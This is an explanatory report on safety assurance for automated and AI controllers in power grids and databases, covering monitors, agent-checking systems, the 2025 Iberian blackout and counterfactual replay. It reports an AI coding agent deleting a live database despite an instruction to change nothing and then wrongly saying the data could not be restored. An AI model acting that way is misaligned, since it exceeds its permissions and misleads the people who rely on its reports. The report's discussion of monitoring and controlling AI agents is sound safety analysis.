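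False alarms add risk too. If the monitor also blocks 1 percent of the safe decisions, the fallback takes over about 110 times a year, and only about ten of those takeovers are necessary. If the fallback overloads a line once in 1,000 takeovers, it would add 0.11 unsafe actions a year, more than half as many as the monitor misses. Staff may be tempted to loosen a monitor when ten out of eleven of its alarms are false.

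The grid operator can find out that its figures are wrong before an overload happens. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend tracking lesser violations, such as a self-driving car coming within a metre of a pedestrian. The operator could count how often the flow passes 900 megawatts.

### Agents that repair databases

A safe action is harder to define for an AI agent than for a controller that must keep a flow below 925 megawatts. For example, suppose a database has one main copy and several standby copies, and the main copy stops answering. If it has crashed, promoting a standby restores service. If only a network link has failed, the old main copy may still be accepting changes, and promoting a standby would leave two main copies with conflicting data.

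Some developers have several language models debate such a decision and vote. He and Yu (2026) object in *Provenance-Isolated Epistemic Quorums* that five models reading the same failed health check still have only one piece of evidence. Their system, PIEQ, treats every language model as untrusted.

1. Collectors sign each measurement and record the independent route it took, such as the database connection or a separate management link.
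2. An agent proposes an action and cites the measurements and written rules that justify it.
3. A conventional program checks the reasoning and counts the independent routes. Promoting a standby requires three.
4. The program keeps every listed explanation that the evidence has not ruled out, and blocks the action unless it is safe under all of them. If in doubt, it orders checks that change nothing.
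5. Before the action takes effect, the program confirms that the evidence, the agent's permission and the state of the system are still current. (The slow Enactor in the AWS outage had checked its plan only once, at the start.)

An early, strict version blocked every unsafe action in 40 test cases, but it also blocked all 19 useful repairs. He and Yu revised it and wrote 36 new incidents involving other kinds of infrastructure, such as internet routing and security certificates. PIEQ's assumptions held in 31 of them. The revised version let one unsafe action through because the infrastructure had changed between two measurements. They added a check for such changes, so their later results on the same incidents are partly a retest.

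The researchers then ran each of the 36 incidents 15 times with live language models. In the 31 incidents where PIEQ's assumptions held, it admitted no unsafe action in 465 runs. In the other five, something PIEQ trusted was deliberately wrong, such as a rule or the recorded route of a measurement. PIEQ admitted unsafe actions in 47 of those 75 runs, and in the remaining 28 only the language models' caution prevented one.

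The 465 runs are weaker evidence than 465 separate incidents would be, because they repeat the same 31 incidents. Even if those were a random sample of real incidents, 31 clean results would only support an upper limit of about 9 percent on the failure rate. They are not a random sample, because He and Yu wrote the incidents.

In another experiment, by He and Yu, a model's caution hid a faulty rule. Agents were run 20 times on each of 12 incidents. They often left out evidence they had, and 20 of 80 possible repairs failed as a result. When He and Yu added a routine that fills in the missing steps of reasoning, all 80 repairs succeeded. But in the one incident that contained the faulty rule, the routine raised the number of unsafe actions from 0 to 20 in 20 runs. When He and Yu tried several models on that incident, two Claude models held back, while two GPT models and a Qwen model applied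 the rule. An operator who counted such caution as a barrier could therefore lose it by switching models.

He and Yu also tested PIEQ on a running three-node PostgreSQL database. After the main copy failed, a language model supervised by PIEQ took 57 to 67 seconds to get a standby promoted, compared with about 10 seconds for the database's own failover software. When only the main network route failed, PIEQ withheld promotion and the main copy kept working. However, the failover software prevented a second main copy in every trial, and He and Yu acknowledge that a conventional supervisor using the same signals would have made the same promotions.

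### Missing evidence

An agent may have permission to promote a standby without any evidence that the standby is up to date. In *Cognitive Admission Control*, He and Yu (2026) propose a system, CAC, that checks for such evidence before an action is allowed. A written policy lists the evidence each type of action requires, including the acceptable sources and maximum age. CAC marks each requirement as satisfied, violated or unknown. If any are unknown, it blocks the action and requests more evidence. If all are satisfied, it issues a single-use certificate for that exact action and rechecks the key conditions before sending the command.

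The policy can also require that no single fault could make all the sources wrong. Three sources that depend on the same component would fail this requirement, however closely they agree.

He and Yu tested CAC on a simple simulated database, without a language model. They wrote 13 scenarios, made 30 variations of each and ran them with seven controllers, for a total of 2,730 trials. A separate part of the test program recorded what happened to the database, so a harmful action could not count as a success just because the controller reported it as one. These are the results for five of the controllers, with 390 trials each.

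| Controller | Completed without harm | Harmful actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checks permission only | 180 | 180 |
| Also checks current conditions | 120 | 30 |
| CAC | 120 | 0 |
| CAC without the shared-fault rule | 120 | 30 |
| CAC without requests for more evidence | 90 | 0 |

CAC completed no more useful work than the simpler check of current conditions. All 30 of that check's harmful actions came from one scenario, in which three sources agreed but shared a fault. CAC blocked the action only because the scenario's description listed the shared component. If the operator of the example grid forgot to list the substation battery, CAC would not detect it.

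In another scenario, the evidence was unavailable, and CAC refused a promotion that would have been safe. In yet another, the action succeeded but the reply was lost, so CAC recorded the outcome as uncertain and did not retry. The invented grid controller would need a similar rule, because retrying with different customers could disconnect another 1,200 megawatts.

He and Yu present these results as evidence of how the prototype behaves, not as a failure rate in service. CAC rechecks conditions before it sends a command, but they may still change before the command takes effect. Both systems depend heavily on people writing the right rules and listing the right dependencies. Engineers can review these rules and lists, but they can't review the weights of five language models in the same way.

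### Several AI-assisted operators on one grid

Monitoring each controller separately may not be enough when many of them respond to one another. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a RAND working paper, explored this with a mathematical game. Some players generate power and others buy it for groups of customers. Each player has its own costs or benefits, and everyone pays a penalty if generation and consumption don't match. In each round, one randomly chosen player may change its output or consumption. It picks action a with a probability proportional to

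exp(T × u(a))

where u(a) is the player's payoff and T sets how strongly it favours the best option. A poor option always has some chance of being picked.

Tapia and colleagues represented AI as the ability to consider every possible action, while players without AI could consider only actions close to their current one. They ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each number of AI players. With one or three AI players among the generators and the same number among the buyers, total welfare rose steadily. With six or more in each group, a growing share of the runs dropped to a much worse state.

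This happens because a player with a wide choice occasionally makes a very bad move. Players with a narrow choice make only small mistakes, which others can easily correct, but they can't make up for another player's large one. When Tapia and colleagues restricted the AI players to nearby actions too, the simulated grid became stable, but welfare settled about 65 times as far below the maximum as in the runs with only one AI player of each type.

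The result supports limiting how much an automated controller can change in one step, but it is weaker evidence about AI itself. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the published model they started from. Their own version, in which every player could consider all actions, also fell into the bad state, though no player was labelled as AI. Three other supposed advantages of AI, including faster decisions and a stronger preference for the best option, caused no comparable decline. The result is also not evidence about blackouts, because the model measures economic welfare, not grid frequency or overloaded lines.

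A later plain-language article from RAND described the work as simulations of "a working power grid", which is an overstatement because the work used an abstract game. The article recommends human oversight, mandatory reporting of AI use, and sandboxes where companies can test AI before connecting it to the grid. The isolation of these sandboxes also needs testing, because in 2026 several AI test environments turned out not to be isolated as their operators had believed.

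### When the fallback needs people

A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, showed that human oversight has limited capacity. The cut affected about a third of the city and left many traffic signals dark. Some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the road, adding to the congestion, and the company suspended its service.

A few days later, Waymo explained that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The company had introduced these confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. Waymo said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power cut, but requests for confirmation rose sharply, a backlog built up, and some cars waited too long for an answer. It said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively, and would improve its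 emergency plans.

A made-up example shows how quickly such a queue can grow. If 20 people each take 30 seconds to handle a request, they can answer 40 a minute. If 100 requests arrive each minute, the backlog grows by 60 a minute. After ten minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 15 minutes.

A test with one car, one dark signal and a free member of staff would not have revealed this, because the power cut was a shared cause that made cars all over the city need the same fallback at once. To test the fallback, Waymo would have had to simulate many requests at once and measure how long the cars waited. The operator of the example grid should do the same if its monitor refers doubtful actions to a control room, because the alarms will probably arrive together during a major disturbance.

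Whether stopping is a safe state also depends on whose safety is considered. A stopped car may protect its passengers and the people nearby while blocking a fire engine. Bloomfield and Rushby had already noted that San Francisco had reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency services.

### What EU law and safety documents add

The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its maker intends it as a safety component in the operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The maker has to manage risks throughout the system's life, control the quality of the training data, document the design and make the system keep logs. The system must also allow human oversight and be suitably accurate, robust and secure against cyberattacks. The Act mentions backup and fail-safe plans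 as ways to achieve robustness but doesn't prescribe a monitor or a maximum failure rate.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. The amendment entered into force on July 27, 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties now apply from December 2, 2027, to critical infrastructure and other uses listed in the Act, and from August 2, 2028, to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Most systems in service before the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly.

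For critical infrastructure, makers assess their own compliance, without an outside body. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but a system that keeps learning in service may change without one in ways that its maker specified and assessed beforehand. An operator should therefore ask for a list of these permitted changes and the tests that cover them.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, a functional safety standard, recommends against using AI to correct faults at safety integrity levels 2 to 4. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, is more open to AI. It sorts uses of AI by their influence on safety, and AI technologies by whether existing safety standards can cover them. It also describes supervising an AI component with a simpler function that keeps the system within safe limits. Because it is a technical report, it offers guidance rather than requirements that a maker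 could claim to meet.

ISO/PAS 8800, also from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles, including training data, the safety argument and monitoring after release. Bloomfield and Rushby say that F3269-17 endorses conventional monitors around suitable AI components in unmanned aircraft, and that UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, has extensive requirements for tracking early signs that a safety claim is failing. None of these documents contains a figure like the 2 percent in the invented case, so the operator still has to measure how often its own monitor misses an unsafe action.

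## Judging a claim that a failure would have been contained

An operator can count the unsafe actions that get past a monitor, but can't observe what a controller would have done in a failure that happened while it was off. Suppose the station in the example grid drops out one evening while the operator has the controller switched off for an update, and customers in neighbouring regions lose supply. The vendor says that version 3.2 would have contained the failure. The operator can't rerun that evening with the controller on, and the next loss of the station will come with different weather, power flows and perhaps software, so it won't show whether the vendor is right.

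Engineers therefore have to replay that particular evening in a model, which takes more than showing that the controller usually works.

### Pearl's three steps

The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out a general method in his book *Causality* (2000). He calls the steps abduction, action and prediction.

1. Infer the actual conditions of the event from the record, including conditions that nobody measured directly.
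2. Change one action in the model and leave those conditions as they were.
3. Compute the outcome.

Usually several sets of conditions fit the record. The answer is then a probability,

P(contained | record) = Σ P(u | record) × C(u)

where u is one possible set of conditions, P(u | record) is how probable the record makes it, and C(u) is 1 if the model with the changed action contains the failure under u, and 0 if it doesn't.

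The first step can change the answer a great deal. Say the link from the power station to the controller is late in 2 percent of all losses. The network log from that evening shows other messages arriving late, which happens in 90 percent of the cases where the link is late and in 5 percent of the rest. The probability that the link was late that evening is therefore

0.02 × 0.9 / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 27 percent

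A vendor who used the general figure of 2 percent would be describing an average evening.

In the second step, the analyst keeps the conditions fixed and recomputes the consequences of the changed action. On the real evening, the backup relays disconnected customers because the frequency had fallen below 59.3 hertz. If the controller had acted in time, the frequency would not have fallen that far and the relays would not have acted. If the analyst copied the relays' action from the record into the replay, the replay would show too many customers disconnected, and the analyst might blame the controller for the extra disconnections.

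### A procedure for replaying an event

Engineers could turn Pearl's steps into a procedure like this.

1. They secure independent logs before anyone starts to argue about them. For the invented event, these include recordings from the station, the relays and the neighbours' meters, with a check of how far the clocks disagree.
2. They reproduce the real event first. With the controller off, the model has to show the failure escaping, at about the right time and for the right reason. The engineers set the acceptance limit beforehand, as in routine model validation.
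3. They change only the disputed action. That means switching on version 3.2 as it existed that evening. If the vendor has since tuned the controller using the recording, the tuned version is irrelevant to the claim.
4. They vary the uncertain inputs over the ranges that the record allows, with likelier values drawn more often.
5. They report a range, and say what the replays that ended in an escape had in common.
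6. They have someone else repeat the work, preferably with a separately built model and their own choice of inputs.

### 188 replays out of 200

Suppose the logs of the invented event show that the station was supplying 1,200 megawatts and that 10,000 megawatts of other generators were running. The frequency fell at between 1.10 and 1.25 hertz per second; the recorder was too coarse to narrow the range. By the usual formula, the inertia constant was between 2.9 and 3.3 seconds. Several relays had an outdated setting, so they disconnected only 500 megawatts of customers instead of 1,200. The frequency fell below 59.0 hertz within a second, and relays at the neighbouring utilities began to disconnect customers there.

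The engineers first replay the event with the controller off. If they assume that the relays disconnected 1,200 megawatts as designed, the model shows no escape. It reproduces the real event only when they enter the 500 megawatts recorded in the logs, so they have to keep that figure in every later replay. The vendor claimed that the controller alone would have been enough, and a replay that turned on the controller and also corrected the relays would not test that claim.

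With version 3.2 on, they run 200 replays. They draw the rate of fall from its range and give the link a 27 percent chance of delivering its message 0.6 seconds late. The controller contains the failure in 188 replays (94 percent, with a 95 percent interval from about 90 to 97 percent).

The link was late in 54 of the replays, and all 12 escapes were among them. With the late message, the controller disconnects its customers only 0.85 seconds after the loss. If the frequency falls by 1.20 hertz per second, it is then at 59.01 hertz, just inside the boundary. If it falls by 1.25 hertz per second, it is at 58.98 and the failure has escaped. (The relays have acted by then as well, so the model also has to check whether the lines to the neighbours can carry the resulting surplus of 500 megawatts. In this example they can.)

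One more log could therefore change the result considerably. The share of contained replays would fall to 78 percent (42 of 54) if the log showed that the link was late, and rise to 100 percent (all of the other 146) if it showed that the link was on time. The overall figure of 94 percent does not show this range, so the engineers should report all three percentages.

The interval from 90 to 97 percent accounts for sampling error in the 200 replays but not for model error. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters, and has no idea what a correct model would show. The probability of containment is then between 85 percent (0.9 × 0.94) and 95 percent (0.9 × 0.94 + 0.1).

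Even if all 200 replays were contained, they would not establish the vendor's usual figure either. The chance of an escape could still be as high as 1.5 percent (with 95 percent confidence), fifteen times the claimed 0.1 percent. The replays also cover only one evening, whereas the claim of 999 in 1,000 applies to every such loss.

### The blackout of April 28, 2025

The grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025. About 55 million people lost power, for up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain. ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission system operators, set up a panel of 49 experts, who published a 472-page final report in March 2026. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel's two leaders came from the Austrian and Hungarian operators, which were unaffected by the blackout, but its members included staff of the Spanish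 and Portuguese operators.

The blackout began with high voltage. Voltage depends largely on reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields in equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. In the lecture slides *Iberian blackout*, Bialek (2026) explains that customers' equipment typically absorbs reactive power. A heavily loaded line also absorbs it, but a lightly loaded line produces it.

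In the half hour before the collapse, power twice began to swing back and forth across the grid. Operators damped the swings by reconnecting ten lines and reducing exports, among other measures. This spread less power over more lines, so the voltage rose. Most Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. When a plant cut its output or disconnected, it absorbed less, so the voltage rose further and more plants disconnected. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives the sequence from the panel's report.

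| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| From 12:32:00 | Voltages rise. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts, and small wind and solar units by 208 |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips because of high voltage and disconnects 355 megawatts |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz lose 727 megawatts of solar generation |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 megawatts of wind and solar generation disconnects |
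| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose step with the rest of Europe, and automatic load shedding starts |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France disconnects, and the collapse is complete |

According to the trade publication Digital Substation, operators had calculated that morning that the grid was "N-1 secure", meaning that it could survive the loss of any single component. That prediction may have been correct, but it did not cover a series of losses in which each one caused the next.

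### What the automatic defences did

Load-shedding schemes disconnected pumps and ordinary customers in both Spain and Portugal, as well as industrial consumers in Portugal, according to a section of the panel's report reproduced in *INFORME FINAL SOBRE EL APAGÓN DEL 28-04-2025 EN ESPAÑA Y PORTUGAL (ENTSO-E)* (2026). Relays also opened the lines to France when the two grids fell out of step, and the link to Morocco when the frequency dropped.

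The panel found that the load shedding had met the applicable requirements. It failed to stop the collapse because it is triggered only by low frequency, and Spain had already lost more than 2,500 megawatts of generation by the time the frequency fell. Disconnecting customers can correct a shortage of generation, but it could not stop the high voltage from disconnecting more plants.

The relays on the lines to France were more successful. A small area of France near the border had a brief disturbance, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. A French operator could fairly say that the failure was almost entirely contained.

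Load shedding probably made the overvoltage worse. Bialek's working paper *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2026) argues that disconnecting customers tended to raise the voltage because their equipment stopped absorbing reactive power and the lines supplying them carried less current. The panel's simplified diagram of causes in ENTSO-E's media briefing, *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), also includes a further loss of reactive power absorption by customers and generators. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the US research institute EPRI, says more cautiously that load-shedding schemes may be less effective when voltage control is impaired and that they sometimes aggravate overvoltage.

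This is good evidence of the effect's direction but not its size. Plants were already disconnecting when the shedding began, and the frequency would presumably have fallen faster without it. Finding out whether the shedding hastened the collapse would require replaying the last few seconds with it switched off.

### The alternatives the panel simulated

In one simulation, the panel gave the grid more reactive power in reserve and concluded that this could have prevented the cascade. In another, it gave the grid more inertia. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's conclusion that Spain and Portugal would have lost step with the rest of Europe even with significantly higher inertia.

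The second result is useful because people disagree about how much inertia the grid had. According to oEnergetice.cz's *Spanish blackout 2025*, a report from Comillas Pontifical University put inertia about 35 percent below ENTSO-E's recommendation and blamed the collapse partly on this shortfall. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says inertia was above the recommendation. If significantly more inertia would not have helped, the panel's conclusion doesn't depend on which of them is right. This is a good reason to vary a disputed input instead of arguing about its value.

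The Comillas report also says that only one gas-fired plant was running in southern Spain, when five would normally have been running in the operating mode meant for such conditions. More gas plants might well have prevented the blackout, but they would have added both inertia and voltage control, so a replay with four extra plants could not show which of the two had helped. The panel's separate simulations suggest that it would have been voltage control.

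The claim that "more reactive power" would have contained the failure is also too vague. Bialek points out that reactive power does not travel well over long distances, and few of the ten conventional plants controlling voltage were near the wind and solar plants in the south-west. Extra capacity in the north might have done little. A testable claim would have to specify the amount, location and response time of the extra reactive power.

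According to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*, Damián Cortinas, who chairs ENTSO-E's board, told Reuters that doubling Spain's interconnections would not have stopped the blackout. He may be right, since the problem was local voltage. But he said this before the panel had finished investigating root causes, and a statement to a reporter is weaker evidence than a simulation that others can repeat.

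The vendor of the invented grid controller might claim that its product would have saved Spain's grid. A model that calculates only frequency would probably support the claim, because European operators keep enough reserves for a sudden loss of 3,000 megawatts, more than the generation lost by the time load shedding began. But the same model would also show the grid surviving without the new controller. Step 2 of the procedure would expose this error before anyone had to argue about the product. In a model that included voltage, disconnecting customers faster might make matters worse.

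### How well the event can be reproduced

The panel had only an incomplete record to compare its model with. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that it could not find out why some generators had tripped because their owners had no fault recordings. The exact order of many events is uncertain because they happened so close together and some clocks were poorly synchronised. The panel adds that its list of trips may be incomplete. According to Digital Substation, there were also too few high-speed synchronised recorders to reconstruct the earlier swings fully.

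ENTSO-E's briefing doesn't give a figure for how far the simulated voltages differed from the recorded ones, so readers can't judge the model from the briefing alone. José Luis Domínguez-García, one of several engineers who commented on the report in Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators*, said that the panel had used a realistic model to simulate data it could not get, and he considered the foundation strong. Álvaro de la Puente Gil also found the report technically sound, but not a definitive reconstruction in every detail.

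Unknown trip causes are a bigger problem for a counterfactual replay than for an ordinary one. To reproduce the real event, engineers can enter each trip at its recorded time, whatever caused it. In a counterfactual replay, where added reactive power keeps the voltage lower, they have to decide whether each plant would still have tripped. They can calculate this for the Granada transformer, because high-voltage protection disconnected it. For the two substations near Badajoz, the panel's first report, in October 2025, gave no known reason. Extra reactive power might have kept 727 megawatts connected if high voltage caused those trips, but the plants might have disconnected anyway if the cause was something else.

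Even an accurate recorder can leave the order of cause and effect unclear. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* describes a reading of 435.4 kilovolts when one plant tripped, just above Spain's upper limit of 435. The instrument calculates each value from a short stretch of the voltage wave, so the panel warned that the loss of generation might already have affected the reading. The voltage may have been below the limit until the plant disconnected.

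These gaps matter less for the conclusion about inertia, because extra inertia would not have lowered the voltage that was disconnecting the plants. The conclusion about reactive power is well supported as an explanation of how the blackout happened. But showing that, say, another 500 units of reactive power at a certain substation would have prevented it would require much better records of the individual trips.

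### A controller's report about itself

Logs from the controller under dispute need particular care, because the fault that made it fail may also have made its report wrong. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's AI agent. He reported that the agent had deleted his live database despite an instruction to change nothing, and had then told him that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried the restore function anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive confirmed that the agent had deleted live data and said that the company had backups.

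Most of the details come from Lemkin's own posts, but the data were restored, so the agent's statement was wrong. A language model can make a confident statement about a backup without having checked it. This error made the damage look worse than it was, and if Lemkin had believed it, he might have abandoned recoverable data. A reviewer therefore can't correct for errors in self-reports just by assuming that the reports are too favourable. A reviewer can check a claim that data cannot be restored by trying to restore them, preferably on a copy.

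Ordinary controllers have a simpler version of this problem. The invented controller's log might record that it sent a command to open a breaker, but the entry would be the same if the breaker had stuck. A meter on the line would show whether the current had stopped.

Suppose the controller's log shows "contained" after 99 percent of contained failures and also after 60 percent of escapes, because the controller cannot detect most of what happens outside its region. Meters at the region's edge show "contained" after 99 percent of contained failures and 2 percent of escapes. A reviewer who starts out 90 percent sure that a failure was contained should be about 94 percent sure after seeing "contained" in the log alone, or 99.8 percent sure after seeing it on the meters alone.

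Organisations also report on their own performance. Red Eléctrica says that the reactors and capacitors it uses to control voltage operated correctly on the day of the blackout. The panel found that about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32 and that operators, who had to switch them by hand, could not connect the rest in time. Both statements can be true, because the devices apparently worked when switched on, but the devices and operators together were too slow.

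The power companies have interests too. Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review, and Iberdrola supplied measurements from 74 points on the grid. According to Bialek, the Spanish regulator opened proceedings in April 2026 over alleged breaches by the grid operator and power companies. EPRI lists independence and unrestricted access to evidence as prerequisites for an effective investigation. The measurements are still valuable, but an investigator should compare them with recordings from someone with nothing to gain.

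### Near misses

A near miss is an event in which a failure almost crossed the boundary. It can support both the operator's view that the barriers are strong and a critic's view that the operator was lucky, though each view would apply to different barriers.

Suppose the invented controller has responded to two losses. It contained the first but failed on the second, and the relays then contained the failure with the frequency at 59.02 hertz. A controller that fails 1 time in 100 would fail once in two losses about 2 percent of the time, while one that fails 1 time in 5 would do so 32 percent of the time. The controller's record is therefore 16 times as likely if it is the worse controller. Relays that fail 1 time in 10 had a 90 percent chance of containing the failure, compared with 50 percent for relays that fail half the time, so the relays' success is only 1.8 times as likely if they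 are the better relays. A report that recorded only two contained losses out of two would omit the controller's failure, which is more informative than the relays' success.

Engineers can estimate how much luck was involved by replaying the failure with the controller and the relays as they were, while varying the conditions that could easily have been different, such as the wind, the consumption in each block and the hour of the loss. If the failure escapes containment in 150 of 200 replays, the real outcome owed a lot to luck.

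People tend to judge near misses by how they ended. In experiments published in 2008, the management researchers Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that people rated a manager whose project was saved by luck almost as highly as one whose project simply succeeded. The physicist Richard Feynman described a similar mistake in his appendix to the 1986 report on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber seal a third of the way through, and NASA officials had cited a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion showed that something was wrong and could not be used to work out how much strength was left.

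Spain also had warnings before the blackout of April 2025. EPRI writes that the voltage had repeatedly exceeded its limits and that protection against high voltage had frequently disconnected plants and customers. EPRI considers these disconnections symptoms of a systemic problem with voltage control, although the grid recovered each time and someone could have counted them as successes. EPRI's interpretation suits the companies that paid for its review, because it directs attention to the grid operator, but the blackout gives it considerable support.

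Official categories can also keep a near miss out of the records. On the day of the blackout, the voltage in Spain was more than 10 percent above nominal for 16 seconds. The European incident scale counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds, so it excluded the overvoltage that helped bring down two national grids. The earlier swings did not meet any of its criteria either. If the cascade had stopped by itself, the lost generation would have counted as an incident on the scale, but the voltage that caused it would not.

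The panel wants operators to investigate every unexpected disconnection of a generator, even on a normal day. A plant that trips at a lower voltage than permitted does little harm on such a day, and its owner can correct the setting before voltage next rises across a whole region.

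## Deciding whether analysis can replace test data

Many containment claims concern events that have never happened, so there is no recording to examine, as there would be after an actual plant trip. The only evidence is calculations, design reviews and tests of something similar, and engineers disagree about when that is enough.

### The argument against untested claims

Suppose the operator of the example grid says its controller would contain the loss of two power stations at once, a total of 2,400 megawatts. The grid has never had such a loss, and the operator has tested the controller only against losses of 1,200 megawatts. A sceptic could argue as follows.

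1. The claim concerns conditions that nobody has seen yet.
2. Only tests in those conditions, or a model validated for them, can support it.
3. The operator has neither.
4. The claim is therefore unsupported.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so the operator can reject it only by disputing at least one of them. The conclusion is also limited, because an unsupported claim may still be true.

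The operator could fairly argue that every future event is new in some respect, and that new conditions matter only if they differ in a way that affects the result. Few people would call every prediction about the next loss of a single station unsupported just because the weather and power flows will be different. But losing two stations might overload a line that stays well within its rating when only one is lost. The operator has to list the differences that could affect the result and deal with each one.

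The premise that only tests or a validated model can support the claim is easier to dispute, because some designs are simple enough that engineers can prove the claim directly. Suppose electricians wire the controller only to customers who together never use more than 2,600 megawatts. No software error can then make it disconnect more than that, and an inspector can confirm this from the wiring and the meters. Or suppose the controller acts when at least two of three yes-or-no signals indicate a lost station. Engineers can check all eight combinations by hand. However, these proofs apply only to the design as described. The eight combinations do not include a signal that arrives 0.6 seconds late, and the wiring limit no longer holds once somebody connects another street.

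Known physics can also support a claim about an event that has never happened. If a grid with 10,000 megawatts of generators running and an inertia constant of 4 seconds loses 2,400 megawatts, the frequency initially falls at 1.8 hertz per second. At that rate, it reaches 59.0 hertz after about 0.56 seconds. If the controller finishes in its usual 0.25 seconds, it has about 0.3 seconds to spare. The formula behind these figures follows from the conservation of energy, which has far more evidence behind it than any model of one grid. But the formula covers only frequency, and the blackout in Spain began with high voltage.

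The operator could also argue that it does have test data, on the components. Suppose the controller has to open 48 breakers, each supplying 50 megawatts to customers, and can tolerate four that stick. If each breaker sticks 1 time in 200, independently of the others, five or more will stick in about 1 loss out of 220,000. The operator can support the figure of 1 in 200 with 598 clean operations, which a large utility might collect in a year. The weak point is the assumption that breakers stick independently. If a very cold night stiffens the grease in many breakers at once in 1 loss out of 500, the risk is more than 400 times as high. Tests of single breakers in a warm workshop would not reveal this.

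Finally, the operator could argue that demanding the test is unreasonable because nobody will ever trip two stations on purpose. The danger explains why the data are missing, but it doesn't replace them. It also applies only to the live grid, since engineers can safely simulate the double loss with the real controller connected. Even so, a rule that accepts only direct tests would leave engineers unable to support any claim about the worst failures. It would also exclude claims about the very low failure rates that Butler and Finelli showed no practical amount of testing can establish.

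The sceptic's premise about evidence is therefore too strict. Analysis can support a claim about untested conditions if it starts from tested ones, accounts for every relevant difference between the two, and uses a method that has correctly predicted other results in advance. If the operator has done none of this, the sceptic is right that the analysis doesn't support the claim.

### How the FAA draws the line for engines

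The blade-off rule, 14 CFR 33.94, requires two engine tests, one for a fan or compressor blade and one for a turbine blade. Paragraph (b), as reproduced on the website CustomsMobile as of February 2026, allows analysis to replace one of these tests under certain conditions.

1. The test it replaces is the one that would throw the rotor less out of balance.
2. The manufacturer shows that the analysis is equivalent to the test.

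The analysis must also draw on rig tests, component tests or service experience, so a calculation from drawings alone would not qualify. The manufacturer must still test a whole engine with the blade whose loss would unbalance it more. On a large airliner engine, that is normally the fan blade because it is much heavier.

The FAA circular on the test describes another substitution. Some turbines are designed to shed their blades if the output shaft loses its load, because the disc might otherwise spin fast enough to burst. If an engine has survived a test of this shedding, its maker need not also test the loss of a single turbine blade, which involves less energy and less imbalance. This reasoning is sound for a metal case, since a fragment with more energy is harder to stop, but the autopilot tests described earlier suggest that it doesn't apply to controllers.

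In April 2009, the FAA issued a policy on using analysis for engines derived from one that has already passed the full test. Turnberg (2012), in *Use of Structural Dynamic Analysis with 33.94 Compliance Policy*, explains that the FAA decides case by case and expects more evidence the more the new engine differs from the tested one.

| How the new engine compares with the tested one | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
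| Identical parts or features, with equal or lower loads | A simple comparison |
| Identical or similar parts, with loads and margins close to the original | Standard stress calculations |
| Different parts, loads and margins | A complex simulation that agrees with an engine or component test |
| Significant differences, and no confident prediction of success or failure | A certification test of the component, such as a blade-off test on a rig |

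For each of the three kinds of analysis, engineers must also know what counts as success or failure.

To validate the engine model, the manufacturer predicts a test result before the test and compares it with the outcome. Calculating the result afterwards is not enough. Engineers may then refine the model, but Turnberg wants the changes to be based on physics, not just to give better answers. He lists containment itself and the way the blade and case break up as difficult to model. This difficulty is probably one reason manufacturers often run rig tests even for derived engines.

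With analysis, engineers can simulate many blade release angles, whereas each engine test destroys an expensive engine and covers only one. Turnberg recommended examining several angles to find the worst, six years before the Southwest flight 1380 accident. In that accident, the blade struck the case at six o'clock, rather than at twelve o'clock as in the test. But his advice concerned the engine, and a model that left out the fan cowl would still not have predicted the accident.

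The European rule, as written, is looser. Turnberg says it accepts an engine test, similarity to other engines or "other acceptable means", and lists it among the pressures on the FAA to allow more analysis. The FAA's approach would suit the claim about two stations. The operator has tested nothing close to a double loss, so standard calculations would not be enough. The operator could use the model to predict the result of a double loss on the test bench, run the test, and use the model for other double losses only if the prediction was right.

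### Making the argument open to attack

An analysis of this kind has many steps, and an error in any of them can go unnoticed. Safety cases are meant to make the steps visible. In templates written for a British defence laboratory, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. Part of the example controller's safety case might look like this.

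- **Claim:** after a loss of 1,200 megawatts, nobody outside the region loses supply.
- **Argument:** this holds if the station's message arrives in time, the controller disconnects the right amount, and the lines to the neighbours can carry the resulting flows.
- **Evidence:** delay tests on the real link, records of the breakers, and a study of the lines.
- **Side claim:** those three conditions are enough, because nothing else could let the failure out.

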